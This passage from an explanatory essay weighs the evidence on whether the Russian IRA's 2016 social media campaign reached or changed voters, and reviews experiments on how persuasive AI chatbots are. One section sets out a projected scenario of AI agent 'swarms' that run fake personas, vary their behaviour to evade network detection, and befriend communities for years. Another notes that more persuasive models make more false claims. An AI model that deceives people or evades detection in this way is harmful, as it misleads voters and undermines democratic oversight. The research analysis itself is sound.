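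Most of these operations may have small audiences partly because companies now look for them, so AI should not be blamed for their limited reach. The IRA had the advantage of surprise. Facebook disabled about 5.8 million fake American accounts in October 2016, but Stretch admitted that its automated tools were not yet designed to find fake accounts that focused on political issues. The IRA's pages therefore had years to grow. The published cases also include only operations that were caught.

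### Could AI agents build the audience too?

In the operations described so far, people still did most of the work of finding an audience. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that this will change. In their view, human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment limited the IRA's reach, and "swarms" of cooperating AI agents would remove all of these limits.

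In one scenario, a single operator uses AI agents to run thousands of personas. The agents map who talks to whom in an online community, work out what its members believe and join in with suitable appeals. They vary their slang, pictures and posting times because investigators usually detect networks by looking for accounts that behave too much alike. They also test different messages and share the ones that get the best response with the other agents. They can do this around the clock for years, so a persona could become a familiar member of a community before it says anything political.

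AI agents would automate the IRA's work of growing pages, courting influential people and maintaining bots. They would also avoid some careless mistakes. DiResta and colleagues found groups of IRA accounts that tweeted at exactly the same moment, and a significant number that staff had registered from the internet address of the IRA's building. With fewer such clues, accounts would last longer, and a page that survives for three years can gather far more followers than one that a platform removes after three weeks. This seems a stronger reason to worry about agents than the number of posts they could write.

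The claim that labour limited the IRA's reach is only partly convincing. Most of its Facebook audience saw its posts because real users shared them. More staff would not have made those users more likely to share, though better-adapted messages might have. But Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm needs measurable feedback to improve, and an operation that attracts as little response as most of Graphika's cases would get little feedback. If much of the response comes from other fake accounts, the agents may learn to write posts that appeal to those accounts rather than to real users.

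A campaign in which thousands of AI agents coordinate among themselves, learn from an audience and keep it for years is still a projection, but investigators have already seen some of the parts. These include the Istanbul company's software for making fake accounts look established and the AI agent that impersonated an activist. The operators of the Burke Institute campaign used a model to approach strangers and ask them to follow a channel, though people directed the posting. Graphika considered the leaked documents from GoLaxy, which claims to build something similar, and wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale campaign of this kind.

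That absence is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary operation, since a good swarm is supposed to escape notice. It is still some evidence, because even if a swarm disguised its accounts, an audience as large as the IRA's would mean millions of real people following and sharing its posts, including some politicians and journalists whose activity many others watch.

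## Whether the posts change opinions and votes

Posts that reach voters may not change their opinions or votes. Even American campaigns, which know their audience far better than the trolls did, struggle to change votes. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 49 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact in general elections at zero.

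To study whether the posts changed opinions and votes, researchers have had to rely on surveys that were already under way for other reasons. An experiment that randomly assigned Americans to follow Russian trolls before an election would give the clearest answer, but it would be unethical. In 2016 it was also impossible, because researchers did not yet know which accounts were trolls.

### Voters whose feeds researchers could see

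*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) reports the best of these surveys. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again in late October, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. Because the respondents had shared their Twitter names, the researchers could collect the 1.2 billion posts from the accounts the respondents followed and check them against Twitter's list of IRA accounts.

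The most exposed 1% of respondents, about 15 people, had 70% of the exposures, and the top 10% had 98%. The study's totals imply that those 15 people averaged roughly 140 IRA posts a day each in their feeds. The least exposed 90% averaged about ten posts each over the whole campaign.

Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures to IRA posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly went to people who already favoured Trump. In the last month before the election, the average respondent's feed contained about four IRA posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

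Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposures changed their minds more between April and the election. They found no meaningful relationship for any of eight issues, including the border wall and the proposed ban on Muslims entering the country, or for how far apart respondents thought the two candidates were. For all but one of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect.

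The results for voting were similar. Compared with no exposure, the observed exposure was associated with a 0.18-point fall in the vote for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78 points. A broader measure, which also counted Clinton supporters who stayed at home or chose a third candidate, fell by 0.4 points. Neither result differs reliably from zero, so they are not evidence that the trolls helped Clinton.

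The study counts every post that could have appeared in someone's feed. In *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023), Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, says the figures are therefore an upper limit on actual exposure. That strengthens the finding that most people saw very little, but it weakens the finding of no effect, because counting unread posts can hide an effect on the people who read them. People also chose whom to follow, and that choice may be related to how their views were already changing.

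Bail and colleagues had earlier found much the same among 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They compared answers from October and November 2017 and found no significant effect of contact with IRA accounts on six measures, including ideology and feelings about the other party. But only 44 people in the main analysis had their first contact between the two surveys. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for a group that small is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could have missed small or medium effects.

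A longer comparison, from February 2016 to April 2018, included 213 people who had contact with the trolls and also found no effect. It could test only for changes in how liberal or conservative people said they were, and those answers rarely change much.

### Could it have decided the election?

Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by about 78,000 votes in total. Clinton needed all three to win, since taking only Michigan and Pennsylvania would have left Trump with exactly the 270 electoral votes he needed. Even a very small effect on votes in these states could therefore have changed the result.

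Eady and colleagues compare the top of their interval with Trump's lead of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, and note that the predicted change was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations. This comparison understates the possible effect on the lead, because a voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the gap between them by two votes. A 0.7-point switch would therefore change the margin by 1.4 points.

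But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so an effect on Twitter users is almost four fifths smaller when averaged over all adults. The table includes both corrections, with Twitter users assumed to be 21% of voters in each state. The Michigan count comes from AP's *Trump wins Michigan by 10,704 votes*, and the Pennsylvania count comes from Akashic's *Pennsylvania 2016 Presidential Election*.

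| State | Trump's lead in votes | Lead in points | Switch needed among all voters | Switch needed among Twitter users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 10,704 | 0.22 | 0.11 points | 0.5 points |
| Pennsylvania | 44,284 | 0.72 | 0.36 points | 1.7 points |
| Wisconsin | about 23,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 points | 1.8 points |

The top of the study's interval, 0.78 points, is enough to flip Michigan but less than half of what the other two states required. An effect of that size would have flipped Wisconsin only if about half of the state's voters used Twitter. So if the national results apply to these states, the study rules out the possibility that the IRA's tweets alone decided the election by persuading the people who received them.

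The Twitter study doesn't rule out that the campaign as a whole changed the election result. About 3.5 times as many Americans used Facebook as Twitter. If IRA posts on Facebook shifted the vote among Facebook users by 0.78 points, the shift across all voters would be 0.57 points, more than enough to change the result in all three states. There is no evidence that the effect was so large, but there is no comparable study of Facebook or Instagram.

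The sample is also too small to examine the three states separately. They cast about a tenth of the national vote, so perhaps 150 respondents lived there, and perhaps 20 of those were Black. The study could easily have missed an effect on turnout among Black voters in Detroit or Milwaukee, whom the IRA had tried to discourage from voting.

### Three arguments that it did have an effect

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication, makes the best-known case for an effect in *Cyberwar* (2018). She argues that Russian help probably elected Trump, drawing on the trolls' posts, polling data, research on media effects and an analysis of how the press used the hacked emails.

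The argument is plausible, but much of it depends on the hacking and leaking operation, which reached voters through ordinary news coverage. It could hold even if the trolls' posts had achieved nothing, so it is weak evidence that posts change votes. The New York Journal of Books review of *Cyberwar* sets out the opposing view, that everything in the campaign together moved the popular vote only about a third of a point from what underlying conditions predicted. That view doesn't settle the matter, because a third of a point was more than Trump's lead in Michigan.

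Ruck (2019), in *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls*, found that when retweets of IRA posts rose, Trump's poll numbers tended to rise about a week later. Every 25,000 extra retweets predicted a gain of about 1%. The polls did not predict later retweets, which is evidence against the idea that the trolls merely became popular when Trump did. The pattern also held after accounting for the popularity of Trump's own tweets, according to Dilanian (2019), in *New study shows Russian propaganda may really have helped Trump*.

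But a third factor could produce the same pattern. If a news story pleases conservatives, they can retweet posts about it within minutes, while pollsters need days to interview people and publish the results. Retweets would then rise before the polls did, even if the trolls had no influence.

The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. One per cent of the 2016 electorate is about 1.4 million voters, or 55 voters for every retweet, and most of the IRA's exposures went to a small group of committed Republicans. Clinton's numbers did not fall when Trump's rose. Ruck attributes this to the posts mobilising conservatives, but Republicans who were slow to accept Trump may have been returning to their party anyway. Asked whether the trolls had changed the result, Ruck told Dilanian that "we still don't know, but we can't rule it out."

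Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, tried to avoid this problem by using Russian public holidays, when many of the trolls had the day off. They found that on those days the trolls posted 35% less and the implied probability of a Republican victory on the betting market PredictIt was about one percentage point lower. American news should not depend on the Russian calendar, so this design is better than Ruck's at separating the trolls' effect from other causes.

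It rests on only 15 holidays, though, so a few chance overlaps with American news can affect the result a lot. In 2016, Nevada Republicans held their caucuses on Defender of the Fatherland Day, several states held primaries on International Women's Day, and the Orlando nightclub shooting took place on Russia Day.

The timing also fits poorly with an effect on voters. Trump's odds dipped on quiet days and then recovered. If the posts were persuading people, a quiet day should only have meant that he missed some gains, unless persuasion wears off almost overnight. A brief dip makes more sense if the trolls affected the mood of the people placing bets. Almond and colleagues call their result consistent with successful interference. They found no detectable effect on the odds for 2020, for which they had only eight holidays.

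Other researchers have found changes in what people post. *Analyzing Twitter Users’ Behavior Before and After Contact* (Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues, 2020) compared users' behaviour before and after an IRA account first contacted them. The frequency and tone of their tweets changed, but the researchers did not claim that the contact caused this. *Measuring the Effect of Russian Internet Research Agency Information Operations* (Gallacher and Heerdink) found that IRA activity had a measurable effect on later conversations among real users of Twitter and Reddit. Trolls may well be able to make online arguments angrier without changing how people vote.

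### What the official investigations concluded

None of the main American investigations estimated how many votes the campaign changed. In January 2017 the US Intelligence Community said it had not assessed the effect on the outcome. When Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein announced the IRA indictment a year later, he said it contained no allegation that the conduct had altered the result, according to *Why the Mueller Indictment Doesn't Allege the Russians Swung the Election* (Dunlap, 2018). He said the same of the hacking indictment that July.

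These statements show only that prosecutors did not allege that the interference had an effect, which the charges did not require them to do. People have sometimes cited them as proof that it had none. The eight main findings of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence cover the IRA's aims, methods and scale. The closest they come to a claim about results is a quotation from Clint Watts, a former FBI agent, who testified that Russian trolls and state media "may have helped sink the hopes" of some candidates in the primaries.

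### Effects that don't depend on persuasion

An influence operation can also do damage by becoming known. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia and the U.S. Presidential Election* lists doubt about the legitimacy of the democratic process as a likely side effect of Russia's activities. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had worked.

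Tucker told Hendrix that Americans had heard for four years that a few people in St. Petersburg might have changed the result of an election. He said this may have made it easier for some Trump supporters to believe Trump's claim, made without evidence, that the 2020 election was fraudulent. Tucker called this speculation and doubted that Russia had planned it. The idea would be hard to test because almost everyone heard about the interference, which leaves no comparison group.

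Operators' own claims, including those in leaked documents, are also poor evidence that anyone changed their mind, because operators have reasons to exaggerate. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, examined leaked files from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind Doppelganger, an operation that imitated the websites of Western newspapers. In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), he argues that the company oversold its results to its funders in the Russian government and used Western reports exposing the operation as proof of success. Alarmed coverage can therefore help a failing operation keep its funding.

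### What AI changes per exposure

An early test of AI-written propaganda used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same claims. They then surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. When a person improved the instructions or picked the best articles, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the originals.

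So even an old model could roughly match human propagandists, which fits what Wack and colleagues found on a real propaganda site. But the increase of about 20 points doesn't show how much a post in a feed changes opinions, because the respondents were asked to read an article and gave their opinion immediately afterwards. The articles were also often on subjects few of them had probably thought much about, such as whom American drone strikes kill.

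In a more recent experiment, reported in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by around 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for political advertisements. Because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot, the experiments also provide much better evidence of causation than any available for the IRA.

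*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested what makes such chatbots persuasive by having nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, though the more persuasive models also made more false claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a percentage point, which is evidence against the common fear that AI propaganda will work mainly by exploiting personal data.

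Hackenburg's team also compared conversations with a short written message from the same model. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive, so the message alone had about two thirds of the effect. Much of the difference between these experiments and a social media feed must therefore come from attention. The participants were paid and spent several minutes on one political question. A chatbot could also answer their particular objections. Someone scrolling past an IRA post might give it a second, with dozens of other political posts nearby.

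Researchers also choose which chatbot each participant talks to in the experiments, so a Trump supporter can end up with one that argues for Harris. Outside an experiment, people choose their conversations, and those most willing to discuss politics with a stranger may have the firmest views. In 2017, the Twitter users most likely to interact with the trolls were those who mainly followed accounts on their own political side.

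Reversing the 2016 result would have taken at least 39,000 switched votes, spread across the three states in the right proportions. Even on the generous assumption that a shift of 3.9 points on Lin's scale means 3.9% of people change their vote, an operation would need a million conversations with supporters of the other candidate, or about one in seven of them in those states. It would need more if the conversations took place long before the election, since Hackenburg's team found that only 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

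At one cent a reply and ten replies per conversation, a million conversations would cost about $100,000, roughly what the IRA spent on Facebook advertisements. Getting a million of the right people to talk would be the hard part. AI agents that spend months befriending people online might reach some of them, but the experiments used recruited participants, so they don't show how many people such an operation would engage.
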